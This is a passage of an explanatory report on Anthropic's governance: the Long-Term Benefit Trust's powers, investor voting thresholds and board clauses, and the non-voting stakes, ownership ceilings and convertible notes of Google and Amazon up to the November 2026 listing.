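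The trustees are at least in a position to object, but they are not publicly known to have opposed management, removed a director or changed a decision about a model. This could be because Anthropic's leaders behaved well or quietly took the trustees' advice, or because the trustees asked few hard questions. The evidence that could show which explanation is right, such as the trust's correspondence with the company, is private.

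The critic suggested several changes that would make the trust's independence more credible. The trust could hire its own staff, including an AI safety researcher whom Anthropic could not fire, and at least one trustee could work full-time. Dario Amodei could also promise employees that he would not maneuver against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and ask employees not to do so either.

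In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Anthropic's trust could face the same pressure if the directors it elects ever dismissed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees own no shares, but the employees do, and investors could threaten to withhold money that the company needs for computing power.

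OpenAI has since given its overseers more explicit powers than Anthropic's trust has. According to Stokel-Walker, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can halt a model's release even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to decide on risky releases. Christiano, the alignment researcher who left Anthropic's trust in 2024, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

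## Powers the voting investors kept before the listing

Some financial investors in Anthropic's private rounds received preferred stock with voting rights. Until the listing in November 2026, they elected one director, who for a time could hold up certain board decisions, and they had a say in changes to the trust. Their rights came partly from the charter, which anyone can buy a copy of from the state of Delaware, and partly from private contracts. Outsiders obtained versions of the charter from 2023, March 2025 and September 2026, and used them to work out how far investors could overrule the trustees.

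After publishing *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Zach Stein-Perlman tried to find out exactly who these investors were, but concluded that public information was not enough. Some Series C shares had votes and others did not, and he could not tell which investors held which kind.

### A director for the preferred stockholders

Venture capital investors usually get the right to name at least one director, according to Chambers' legal guide *Venture Capital 2025*. They also typically vote as a group on mergers, winding up the company, dividends, new shares that would rank equal to or above theirs, and charter changes that would hurt them. Stein-Perlman described most of Anthropic's charter as "standard corporate stuff", so the company's voting preferred stockholders probably had most of these rights.

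The voting preferred stockholders chose one member of Anthropic's board, called the Electing Preferred Director. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, held the seat. Like any director, she could not lawfully put Spark's interests first, but investors naturally choose someone likely to see things as they do.

One vote on a board of five or seven seldom decides the outcome, so investors often negotiate a list of decisions that require their director's approval. The list usually goes into an investors' rights agreement. The model version from the NVCA, the trade association of American venture capital firms, covers "certain other matters" besides the usual rights to receive information and invest in later rounds. The *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2017) of Spero Therapeutics, an antibiotics developer, has a section titled "Matters Requiring Investor Director Approval". Such lists commonly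 include large loans, deals with insiders, and the hiring or dismissal of senior executives.

### The 61% clause

Anthropic's March 2025 charter contained a weaker form of this veto that was not in the 2023 version. For matters listed in the investors' rights agreement, the board could need approval from either the Electing Preferred Director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. The list was not public while the clause was in force.

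The veto was weaker than usual because the other directors could override Razavi if enough of them agreed. The directors elected by the trust could not do so alone. The trust had the right to elect three of the five directors, enough to pass an ordinary motion. But a listed matter needed either Razavi's support or a fourth vote, because the threshold was 61% and three of five is 60%. A threshold of "at least 60%" would have let the three approve listed matters without Razavi. No public document explains why Anthropic and its investors chose 61%.

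The clause would have had the same effect on the larger board of 2026. Anthropic had seven directors after Vas Narasimhan joined, and the trust had chosen four of them, or 57%. The table shows how many votes the other directors would have needed to approve a listed matter without Razavi. The rows for 2026 apply only if the clause was still in force then, which is unclear.

| Board | Directors serving | Votes needed without Razavi | Directors elected by the trust |
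| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1 |
| From May 2025 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 2 |
| If the trust had filled three of five seats | 5 | 4 (80%) | 3 (60%) |
| February 2026 | 6 | 4 (67%) | 3 (50%) |
| After Narasimhan joined | 7 | 5 (71%) | 4 (57%) |

The clause would have mattered most in a dispute with the chief executive. The charter that Stein-Perlman read in 2024 provided for a board of five, on which the trust would eventually elect three directors, the voting preferred stockholders one and the common stockholders one. If Dario Amodei held the common stockholders' seat and dismissing a chief executive were on the private list, the trust's three directors could not dismiss him on their own, because three of five is 60% and the clause requires 61%. Amodei's abstention would not help them, since the threshold is a share of all directors serving. The fourth vote would have to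 come from Amodei or Razavi, so in practice Razavi would decide.

The trust could not get around this by replacing its own directors, since it would still have only three. Its strongest power, to install a board that would change the company's leadership, might therefore have depended on a director chosen by investors. That depends on what the list covered. If it covered only loans and deals with insiders, for example, the trust's directors could have dismissed Amodei by three votes to two.

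Razavi's veto let her block the listed matters, but she could not pass anything alone, and on other matters she had one vote like everyone else. The clause would have mattered most if the trust had filled three of five board seats, but it never filled its third seat while the board had five members. For most of the time the clause is known to have existed, the trust's slowness in filling its seats limited its influence more than the clause did.

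### The threshold for changing the trust

Investors also had a say in any change to the trust. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained power, but did not give their size.

In June 2024, Stein-Perlman found a set of percentages in the charter called the Transfer Approval Threshold. Stockholders could reach the threshold if three groups separately approved a change, or through a single vote with a higher bar.

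| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Separate votes: all other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Or a single general vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Neither route counted non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own share. The higher figures, which made it harder for investors to alter the trust, took effect one year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. If Anthropic had raised money slowly, they would have taken effect in May 2028. Because investors put in money quickly, Anthropic passed the $6 billion milestone early and the change came two and a half years sooner.

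A small group could block a change in the separate votes even if nearly everyone else wanted it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each. If their voting stakes were also equal before the listing, five of them would have held 71% of the founders' stock, short of the 75% required from November 2025. Any two founders could therefore have blocked this route, whereas the earlier rule would have required four to do so.

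The Series A investors also had a separate vote, although their $124 million was less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised before the listing. Jaan Tallinn, who led that round, co-founded Skype and has long funded work on the dangers of AI. How the Series A investors would have voted is not public, but some had backed the company partly because of its mission. Holders of more than half of that series could have protected the trust from later investors who cared mainly about returns, at least on this route.

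Changing the charter's articles on the Class T stock, or its rules for amendments, also required the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of four to seven members, any two directors could block such a change, but one could not. Jay Kreps was the only director chosen by the trust until Reed Hastings joined him in May 2025. From then on, the two could have blocked such an amendment together, nine months before directors elected by the trust made up half the board.

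### How shares without votes helped those who had them

The single vote was how investors might have overridden the founders. Whether they could do so depended partly on how many of Anthropic's shares had no vote.

If the company had 100 shares, with 12 owned by the founders and 28 non-voting shares owned by strategic investors, 72 shares would carry votes. The founders would have 12 of those votes, or 16.7%, and the other voting shareholders would have 60, or 83.3%. Even if the others all wanted to change the trust, they would fall short of the required 85%, so the founders could block this route by themselves. If the strategic investors' shares also carried votes, the founders would have only 12%, and the others, with 88%, could change the trust without them.

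The example is realistic but not exact. Amazon and Google together owned 28% after the listing, but much of Amazon's stake was in convertible notes before then. Estimates of the founders' holdings vary. Dina (2026), in *'Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth'*, put them at about 2% each, or 14% in total, which would give the founders 19% of the votes in this example. The share counts that Lichtenberg took from the prospectus imply about 10% in total and just under 14% of the votes. With that share, the founders would have needed allies with a little over 1% of the votes, which they could probably have found among the other common stockholders.

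In general, the founders could block the single vote on their own if they held more than 15% of the voting shares. Because 28% of all shares were non-voting, that threshold equaled 10.8% of the company.

Non-voting shares increase the weight of every vote, not just the founders'. In the example, a venture capital firm with 5% of all the shares would have 6.9% of the votes, but the balance between it and the founders would not change. Google and Amazon, the two investors with the largest stakes, cannot join a coalition against the trust. When a proposal needs 85%, losing two such potential supporters usually hurts those who want change. The same rule would have hurt the trust if Google and Amazon had been on its side, because they could not have voted to defend it.

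The founders' ability to block protected the trust only as long as they supported it. If they and most of the voting investors had turned against it, both routes would have been open.

### The argument that the trust might be powerless

Before he obtained the charter, Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders did not know how large a supermajority was required or who held the voting shares, and he suspected that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could easily reach the threshold. The trust agreement might also contain other weaknesses.

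On this view, stockholders' power could matter even if they never used it, because trustees who expected investors to overrule them might never appoint a director whom investors opposed. Stein-Perlman also argued that Anthropic could easily have published a percentage, so its silence suggested that the number would look bad. He objected mainly to the secrecy, and accepted that someone might need to step in if the trustees collapsed or acted illegitimately.

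The charter weakened several parts of this argument. The thresholds were high, and Stein-Perlman tentatively called them "super reasonable" after studying the early funding rounds. Anthropic's silence had therefore been poor evidence about the percentages. It later became public that Google and Amazon had no voting shares, so they could not have supplied any of the supermajority. Stein-Perlman found no major problem in the rest of the charter, but warned that he was not a lawyer and would probably have missed a well-hidden loophole.

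Other questions remained open because the answers were in private contracts. One was which long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement in court. The lawyers who drafted the trust described these stockholders by their percentage of Anthropic's equity rather than of its votes, which, read literally, could include Google and Amazon. A participant in the online discussion plausibly suggested that the requirement to have held the shares for some time is meant to stop an activist investor from buying a large stake, forcing Anthropic to put profit first and selling once the share price rose.

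Anthropic's voting agreement may also have constrained the trust. In such agreements, stockholders promise to vote for each other's candidates. The NVCA model, for example, gives investors the right to designate certain directors. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's article noticed that the charter seemed to allow the trust's share to come under the agreement, and asked whether this let anyone else direct how the trust voted. Two years later, loops also thought the charter implied that the trust had signed the agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in certain ways. The charter alone isn't enough to tell whether it did, since the trust could also have signed for a harmless reason, such as confirming how the board's seats were divided.

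Even flawless documents would have resolved only part of the original worry. Another participant pointed out that many boards that look sound on paper achieve little in practice, and that outsiders can rarely tell which ones work.

### Did the charter contain an override?

In October 2026, loops read the charter Anthropic had amended the month before and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust. This seems at first to contradict earlier accounts that 85% of the general vote could change it.

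Anthropic could have removed an override in the meantime, but the charters suggest a different explanation. In a 2024 footnote to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman wrote that the Class T stock seemed to last forever unless the trust decided to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the trust while the stock existed. He thought this reading "seems crazy" because it conflicted with the article that set a threshold for amending the trust's rights. He assumed he had misunderstood something and did not pursue the question.

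Loops found the conversion rule in the same numbered section of the 2026 charter. It allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary common stock only if the trust consented and a supermajority of several classes of shares approved. Stein-Perlman's strange reading was therefore probably right, and the Transfer Approval Threshold was only one of several approvals needed to change the trust's rights.

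Delaware law supports this interpretation, because it would have given the trust, the only holder of Class T stock, a separate vote on any amendment that worsened its rights. The trust could therefore have blocked an amendment taking away its power to elect directors, even if 85% of the general vote and 75% of the board had favored the change.

Anthropic has said that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This can be consistent with the charter's consent requirement if the override was in the trust agreement. If that agreement let a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees or end the trust, the new trustees, or whoever received the share, could then give the consent that the charter required. Loops likewise concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust's own rules. The trust agreement may have used the same thresholds as the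 charter, since they fit well with Anthropic's description of supermajorities that rise as the trust gains power, but the charter does not establish this.

If the thresholds were the same, the voting investors probably could not have overridden the trust without the founders. Nearly all of them would have had to agree, and the founders would have had to have few allies among the other common stockholders. The trust was much more vulnerable to founders and investors acting together, because the trust agreement might have let them bypass the directors' power to block an amendment. Stein-Perlman's argument about intimidation would apply mostly to a dispute in which the trustees faced both groups alone.

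The trustees could read the trust agreement that governed them, but while it was secret, employees, customers and the public could not judge how secure the trustees' positions were. Anthropic presented its business to stock market investors, as Bilanz reported, before it published the agreement. When Anthropic published it, the company was about to replace the share classes on which the old thresholds depended, and different rules have applied since the listing.

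### What was gone by September 2026

The charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026 no longer contained the 61% clause. The company had dropped it at some point in the previous eighteen months.

Its removal helped the trust most. Under the charter, the trust's four directors, once all were in place, could now win any ordinary board vote four to three without an investor's approval. But while Kreps's seat was empty, the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust could not immediately use this power.

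The September charter gave the Electing Preferred Director only one special role, which concerned dilution. A simple majority of the board could issue new shares, up to the number the charter authorized. But if Razavi did not approve certain new shares, such as those for a new employee stock option plan, the preferred stockholders could receive a better conversion rate as compensation.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and an investor holds preferred stock bought at $10 a share that converts into 10 million common shares. The company then issues 10 million new shares to employees at $1 each, raising $10 million. At the investor's price, that money would have bought only 1 million shares. The usual formula lowers the investor's conversion price from $10 to $10 × (100 + 1) ÷ (100 + 10), or about $9.18, so the preferred stock converts into about 10.9 million common shares.

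Razavi could therefore make the founders and other common stockholders bear more of the dilution from such a plan, but under the charter she could not stop it, and the employees would still get their shares. Loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably gave her further powers. Rijo lists an investors' rights agreement among the documents that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, but by then the charter no longer contained the clause allowing the agreement to require her vote.

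Voting investors still had their ordinary votes, and Anthropic needed those votes once more before the listing. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the founders collective control of most corporate matters. Creating that class required a charter amendment.

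The stockholders evidently agreed, since the founders received their special share in November. Investors gave up a good deal of influence. The preferred stockholders lost their separate board seat, and the three directors the trust didn't choose would now be elected in a general vote in which the founders had a majority. But the investors had a strong reason to accept. After years of holding stock that was hard to sell, they would own publicly traded shares, and anyone who disliked the founders' control could eventually sell.

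## Google's stake: a 15% ceiling and no vote

When Anthropic asked its stockholders in September 2026 to give the founders control, Google had no ordinary vote, although it owned about seven times as many shares as any one founder. In February 2023, the Financial Times reported that Google had paid about $300 million for roughly a tenth of the company. Google joined the Series C that May, and in October the Wall Street Journal reported that it had promised up to $2 billion more, with $500 million paid upfront. Google invested another $1 billion in January 2025, according to the Financial Times.

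Google was funding a competitor, since it sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, saw the investment as a hedge that lets Google benefit from Gemini's success without losing out if Claude succeeds.

### What the 2025 court filings disclosed

Google and Anthropic kept the size of the stake secret until March 2025, when it was revealed through documents Anthropic had filed in an antitrust case about Google's search engine. The figures were redacted in the public copies, but Anthropic's lawyers sent out an unredacted version, according to the technology writer Siegler.

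Metz, Grant and McCabe (2025) reported in *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to a board observer, who attends meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. An observer can matter a great deal when the investor is a competitor, because board papers describe future products and prices.

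Google had invested more than $3 billion by then and was due to invest another $750 million that September through a convertible note the companies had agreed on in 2023. Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* dates the 15% ceiling to the same year and says the note would bring Google's stake up to it.

### How the ceiling works as the company issues shares

The ceiling limits the fraction of Anthropic that Google may own, but not the amount it may spend. Whenever Anthropic sells shares to other investors, Google's fraction falls, so Google can buy more without exceeding the ceiling.

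GIC (2026), one of two lead investors in Anthropic's Series G of February 2026, announced that the round raised $30 billion and valued the company at $380 billion, including the new money. An investor that owned 14% beforehand and bought nothing would have ended with 12.9% (14% × 350/380). The Series H in May raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, again including the new money. If the same investor had bought nothing in that round either, its stake would have fallen to 12.0%. To stay at 14%, it would have had to buy 14% of both rounds, for $13.3 billion.

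Now suppose that Google owns 14% of Anthropic after the Series H, a stake worth $135.1 billion, and wants to buy new shares at the same price until it reaches 15%. Its investment adds to the value of the whole company as well as to its own holding. If it invests *x* billion dollars, it reaches the ceiling when

(135.1 + *x*) ÷ (965 + *x*) = 0.15

which gives *x* = 11.35. Google could therefore invest about $11.4 billion, more than three times what it had put into Anthropic in the two years to March 2025. If it bought shares from other stockholders instead, the company would not grow, and Google would reach the ceiling after spending $9.65 billion.

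The room under the ceiling grows in proportion to the valuation:

| Valuation | Value of a 14% stake | New money before reaching 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $61.5 billion (March 2025) | $8.6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $380 billion (February 2026) | $53.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $965 billion (May 2026) | $135.1 billion | $11.4 billion |

The first row roughly matches the $750 million note, which fits Thurrott's account. But the companies agreed on the note in 2023, when they could not have known the 2025 valuation, so the match may be partly luck.

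### From $3 billion to $33 billion

*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026. Google would pay $10 billion immediately and the other $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones. The 15% ceiling could have limited this investment. If Google had owned 14% and spent the full $40 billion on new shares at the Series H price, it would have ended with 17.4%.

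Google invested in stages, while other investors were also buying. It first bought about $10 billion of non-voting Series G-2 preferred stock. It then contributed several billion dollars to the Series H under its existing commitment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Amazon supplied only $5 billion of the $15 billion from cloud companies' earlier commitments, so Google probably supplied close to $10 billion. This would explain why the October prospectus showed only $20 billion of Google's conditional money remaining.

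Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the listing price. Any purchase would reduce the conditional money by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Google used the whole option in November, which by Zinner's account left $10 billion for Anthropic to draw later.

Google invested another $10 billion, which bought about 120 million shares at the final price of $83. Two days before the listing closed, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gave a figure of 135 million, based on an assumed price of $74. Google's percentage fell despite the investment because it bought less than a tenth of the new shares Anthropic sold in the offering and the private sale.

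After the listing, Google owned 1.77 billion shares, or 13.4% of the company, all Class N stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued them at about $147 billion and put Google's total investment at about $33 billion. Google invested roughly nine-tenths of that money after March 2025, yet its stake fell from 14% to 13.4%.

### A ceiling that Google can waive

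Anthropic and Google kept the ceiling. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the amended prospectus, gives Google's limit as 14.99%, which is nearly the same as in 2025 but strictly below 15%.

Google may be further below its limit than 13.4% suggests, because that figure is based only on shares Anthropic has already issued. On the same basis, Amazon owned 14.6%, although its limit is 12%. Amazon's limit therefore appears to be based on a larger total, perhaps one that includes shares promised but not yet issued. If Google's limit is based on the same total and Amazon is exactly at its limit, Google has only about 11%.

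The ceiling is also weaker than the 2025 reports implied. Zinner (2026) writes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Google and Amazon can each waive their own limits. Lichtenberg's report that Amazon chose not to waive its limit for the listing supports this. If Zinner is right, Anthropic could not rely on the ceiling to stop Google from going above 15%, though Google might have to notify regulators first.

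Investors themselves often ask for such limits, which lawyers call blockers, to avoid accidentally crossing a threshold at which they would have to file reports or face an official review. Without a blocker, Google could end up above 15% without buying anything, for instance if Anthropic bought back other investors' shares.

Google can still give Anthropic more money than the ceiling allows it to put into shares. Under the purchase agreement for the listing, if the full purchase had taken Google over its limit, it would have received fewer shares and the rest of its money would have gone into what EconoTimes calls a rollover note. Zinner describes such notes as interest-free. For example, if only $6 billion of a $10 billion purchase fitted under the ceiling, Google would receive $6 billion of shares and a $4 billion note. Anthropic would get the full $10 billion in cash but would owe Google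 $4 billion until the note converted or Anthropic repaid it.

It is hard to tell how close the last $10 billion could bring Google to its 15% limit. Anthropic filed its financing agreements with the October prospectus, but Rijo found that the company had blacked out several conversion prices and the revenue targets that Google's money depends on.

Having no vote also affects what the public learns about the relationship. The prospectus's sections on principal stockholders and related-party dealings define both groups by voting stock, so, as Cape Fear Advisors pointed out, they leave out the largest investors who are also suppliers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also doesn't name Anthropic in its 2026 filings, referring only to "a private company". Much of the information is elsewhere in the prospectus, but investors have to piece it together.

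### The Justice Department's proposal to make Google sell

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The Justice Department then proposed remedies that included making Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies. People were starting to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. A monopolist that owned part of the chatbot companies would have less reason to compete with them and might gain influence over them.

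Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the court that the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups. Reuters reported that Anthropic had also warned the judge that a sale would give OpenAI and its partner Microsoft an advantage.

Google had no votes to lose in a forced sale, but the sale could still have hurt Anthropic. Google would have had to find buyers for its 14% stake, possibly by a deadline, which could have lowered the price of Anthropic's own new shares. Anthropic would also have lost an investor willing to invest much more.

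The department withdrew the proposal in March 2025, shortly before the newspaper report on Google's stake. It said evidence from AI companies had persuaded it that a ban could have unintended consequences, and it asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Mehta's final remedies, announced that September, left the stake in place. Google has since invested about $30 billion more, so the withdrawal was worth far more to Anthropic than the stake's 2025 value of less than $9 billion suggests.

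### Material influence in UK law

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the partnership in 2024. It can investigate a deal as a merger only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control and the target meets a test of size or market share. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", which means the investor can meaningfully affect a company's commercial policy, even if it cannot dictate it.

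The CMA looks first at voting power. In its guidance, it treats a stake above 25% as likely to give material influence, because major decisions at a British company usually need 75% of the votes and an investor with more than a quarter can block them. The CMA may also examine any stake of 15% or more, and occasionally a smaller one. If many stockholders do not vote, an investor with much less than 25% may be able to block a decision. In 2007, British authorities found that the broadcaster BSkyB had material influence over its competitor ITV with a 17.9% stake.

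Besides votes, the CMA considers whether an investor has seats on the board, whether other directors are likely to defer to its expertise, and whether the company depends on it for money or supplies. When Amazon bought 16% of the food delivery company Deliveroo, the CMA concluded that the stake could give Amazon material influence, partly because it could appoint a director.

In November 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The CMA therefore had no power to investigate the partnership as a merger and did not rule on whether it harmed competition. Google had no votes or board seat, so any influence would have come mainly from its money and computing contracts.

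Google's investment in Anthropic and the business between the two companies have both grown greatly since the 2024 decision. Google has now invested about ten times as much as it had by early 2025, and Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. The decision is therefore weak evidence about Google's influence today. An authority that applied the same test again could reach a different conclusion even if Google had never received a vote.

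Taking away an investor's votes does not solve another competition problem. If Google loses a customer to Claude and Anthropic earns $100 million in profit from that customer, Google's stake gives it a claim on $13.4 million of that profit. Google therefore has slightly less reason to compete for the customer. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she led the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

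### Competition law or Anthropic's mission?

Google's terms look much like what a competition lawyer would have recommended. The ceiling is just below the level at which the CMA may examine a stake as a matter of course. In the United States, a company must usually notify the government and wait before buying a large voting stake in another company, but generally not before buying non-voting stock. American law also generally bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, which would have made it risky for a Google executive to join Anthropic's board. Even board observers attracted attention, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024 while regulators were examining that partnership.

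Companies used similar terms long before AI safety became a concern. Lichtenberg compares Google's and Amazon's stakes to Microsoft's 1997 rescue of its competitor Apple, when Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple stock. Microsoft was also under antitrust scrutiny at the time.

But Anthropic withheld votes from investors who raised no such problem. Dario Amodei has said in an interview that he sold non-voting shares to Sam Bankman-Fried, who led the Series B, and kept him off the board. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, did not compete with Anthropic. Amodei said he did this because he had seen warning signs about Bankman-Fried, so the episode is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to choose who had power over it than that it was concerned with public benefit. Anthropic had also made plans in 2021, well before Google invested, for the body that became the trust.

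Anthropic also issued non-voting shares to its suppliers in 2026. These went to the memory maker Micron and the chipmaker TSMC, neither of which sells competing AI models. Financial investors such as Spark Capital did get votes in earlier rounds. Anthropic seems to have been most careful about companies that did other business with it, whether or not they were competitors.

The limits on Google's access to Anthropic's technology fit both explanations. While Khan's FTC was examining the partnerships, The Information reported that neither Google nor Amazon had access to the weights of Anthropic's models, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy of a model. Microsoft, by contrast, had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4. Keeping the weights from Google protects Anthropic's business from a competitor and means one fewer company could release or misuse a dangerous model.

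The best evidence of the ceiling's purpose is that Google can waive it itself. This makes competition law or a similar regulatory concern the more likely explanation. If Anthropic had wanted the ceiling mainly to protect its mission, it would have had good reason to require its own consent or the trust's for a waiver.

Google generally cannot convert its non-voting Class N shares into voting shares for its own use. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides that these shares generally gain votes only when their holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party. Competition law gave both companies a reason to agree to this, but it did not require Anthropic to withhold every vote from a stockholder with less than 15%. Withholding every vote protects Anthropic's independence even if regulators lose interest in Google's stake.

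## Amazon's stake: convertible notes that became non-voting shares

Amazon invested about half as much in Anthropic as Google did, yet after the November 2026 listing it owned slightly more of the company, 14.6% against 13.4%, and could eventually own 23.6%. Like Google, Amazon competes with Anthropic, through its Nova models, and has no vote there. But Amazon began as a lender, and nearly half of the stock it can claim has yet to be converted from debt.

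### From $4 billion to $18 billion

In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It paid $1.25 billion that month and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). In return, it received two notes that could convert into non-voting equity in certain circumstances. In November 2024, Amazon promised another $4 billion, again through notes. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's quarterly report records $8 billion of notes bought from 2023 to 2025.

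In 2026, Amazon bought stock instead. Nolan reported that it invested $5 billion in the spring and committed up to $20 billion more. In May, it put another $5 billion into the Series H, which counted towards its earlier commitments, so about $15 billion probably remained. That money depends on targets for computing capacity, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. By the listing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in total.

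### How the notes became Class N stock

Amazon first converted some of its notes into non-voting preferred stock. On 31 March 2026, it held preferred stock worth $32 billion and notes worth $42.2 billion. It bought more preferred stock that spring. The share counts and prices below reflect Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September.

At the listing, all of Amazon's preferred stock became Class N stock, but only a small part of its notes did. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the notes still outstanding had a principal of $6.2 billion and entitled Amazon to 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. Notes for 293 million of those shares converted, and the rest became rollover notes.

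| Source of Amazon's shares | Class N shares |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred stock that converted at the listing | 1.644 billion |
| Notes that converted at the listing | 0.293 billion |
| **Held after the listing** | **1.936 billion** |
| Rollover notes, not yet converted | 1.548 billion |
| **Total if every note converts** | **3.484 billion** |

The average of $3.37 combines two prices, which Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts at about $2.09 and $5.05, depending on the year of the investment. These prices fit the total if about $2.2 billion of the principal converts at the lower price and $4.0 billion at the higher. In that case, about $1.8 billion of Amazon's first $4 billion converted before the listing, and none of its second $4 billion did.

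The rollover notes can convert at the end of each quarter, subject to a limit on Amazon's ownership. If Anthropic's shares fell below $3.37, the notes would convert at a lower price, so Amazon would receive more shares. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by maturity.

Amazon took no part in the private sale that accompanied the listing. It had a good reason not to, because under the ownership limit, any share it bought at $83 might have reduced the number it could get by converting its notes at about $3.37 a share.

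### Why notes delay the questions of size and votes

An investor who buys stock knows immediately what percentage of the company it owns, but a noteholder's percentage depends on the conversion price and on how many other shares exist when the note converts. For example, $4 billion of notes at $5.05 a share would convert into 792 million shares. That is 9.0% of the total if there are 8 billion other shares, but only 5.7% if the holder waits until there are 13 billion.

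Outsiders did not know the conversion prices, so they could only estimate Amazon's stake. After news of Google's 14% stake came out in March 2025, Siegler tried to work out Amazon's from it in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake* and expected Amazon's to be much larger. By June 2026, Nolan was citing estimates in the "mid-to-high teens". Others divided the value of Amazon's holdings by the value of Anthropic and got close to 20%, but INDmoney warned that this method did not give a confirmed ownership percentage.

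The notes also gave Amazon no votes, because it held them as a lender. Under Amazon's terms, they could convert only into non-voting stock, so conversion would not give it votes either. As with Google's shares, the stock generally gains voting rights only when Amazon sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

Amazon loses little by waiting to convert its notes. Class N stock has no vote and Anthropic plans no dividends, so the main advantage of converting is being able to sell the shares on the stock market. Until it converts, Amazon keeps a lender's right to repayment, which ranks ahead of stockholders' claims if the company fails.

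### Did Amazon exceed a 12% limit?

When Anthropic published its financing contracts in October 2026, Rijo reported that Amazon "caps its stake at 12%". The final prospectus, less than a month later, listed Amazon at 14.6%. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things.

Amazon's notes can convert only while its stake, as the contract measures it, stays at or below 12%. Amazon can waive this limit but, according to the prospectus, "has elected not to waive" it for the listing.

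This explains why most of the notes did not convert, but it doesn't explain why some did. Amazon's preferred stock alone gave it 1.644 billion shares, or 12.4% of the 13.22 billion outstanding after the listing. By that measure none of the notes could have converted, so the contract must use a different one.

The likeliest explanation is that it divides by a larger number of shares, including some that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those for employees' stock options. Amazon's percentage varies widely with the shares that one counts:

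| Amazon's shares | All shares counted | Amazon's percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.94 billion held | 13.22 billion outstanding | 14.6% |
| 1.94 billion held | 18.14 billion, including all promised shares | 10.7% |
| 3.48 billion if every note converts | 14.77 billion outstanding after conversion | 23.6% |
| 3.48 billion if every note converts | 18.14 billion, including all promised shares | 19.2% |

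Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, which lies between the totals in the first two rows. The contract might count only some of the promised shares. It might also exclude some of Amazon's own shares from the limit, such as those it bought in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' analysis does not give the contract's definition of the limit.

Amazon's notes converted into 292,768,653 shares, which looks like the result of a formula that converted as many shares as the limit allowed. There is no evidence that Amazon exceeded the limit, and notes for 1.55 billion shares stayed unconverted, which suggests that the limit worked.

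As with Google's ceiling, how long the limit holds Amazon back depends on how many shares Anthropic issues to others. Under a 12% limit, every 100 new shares issued to others would let Amazon hold about 14 more (12 ÷ 88 × 100). On that basis, Anthropic would have to issue about 11 billion new shares, nearly doubling its share count, before all the notes could convert.

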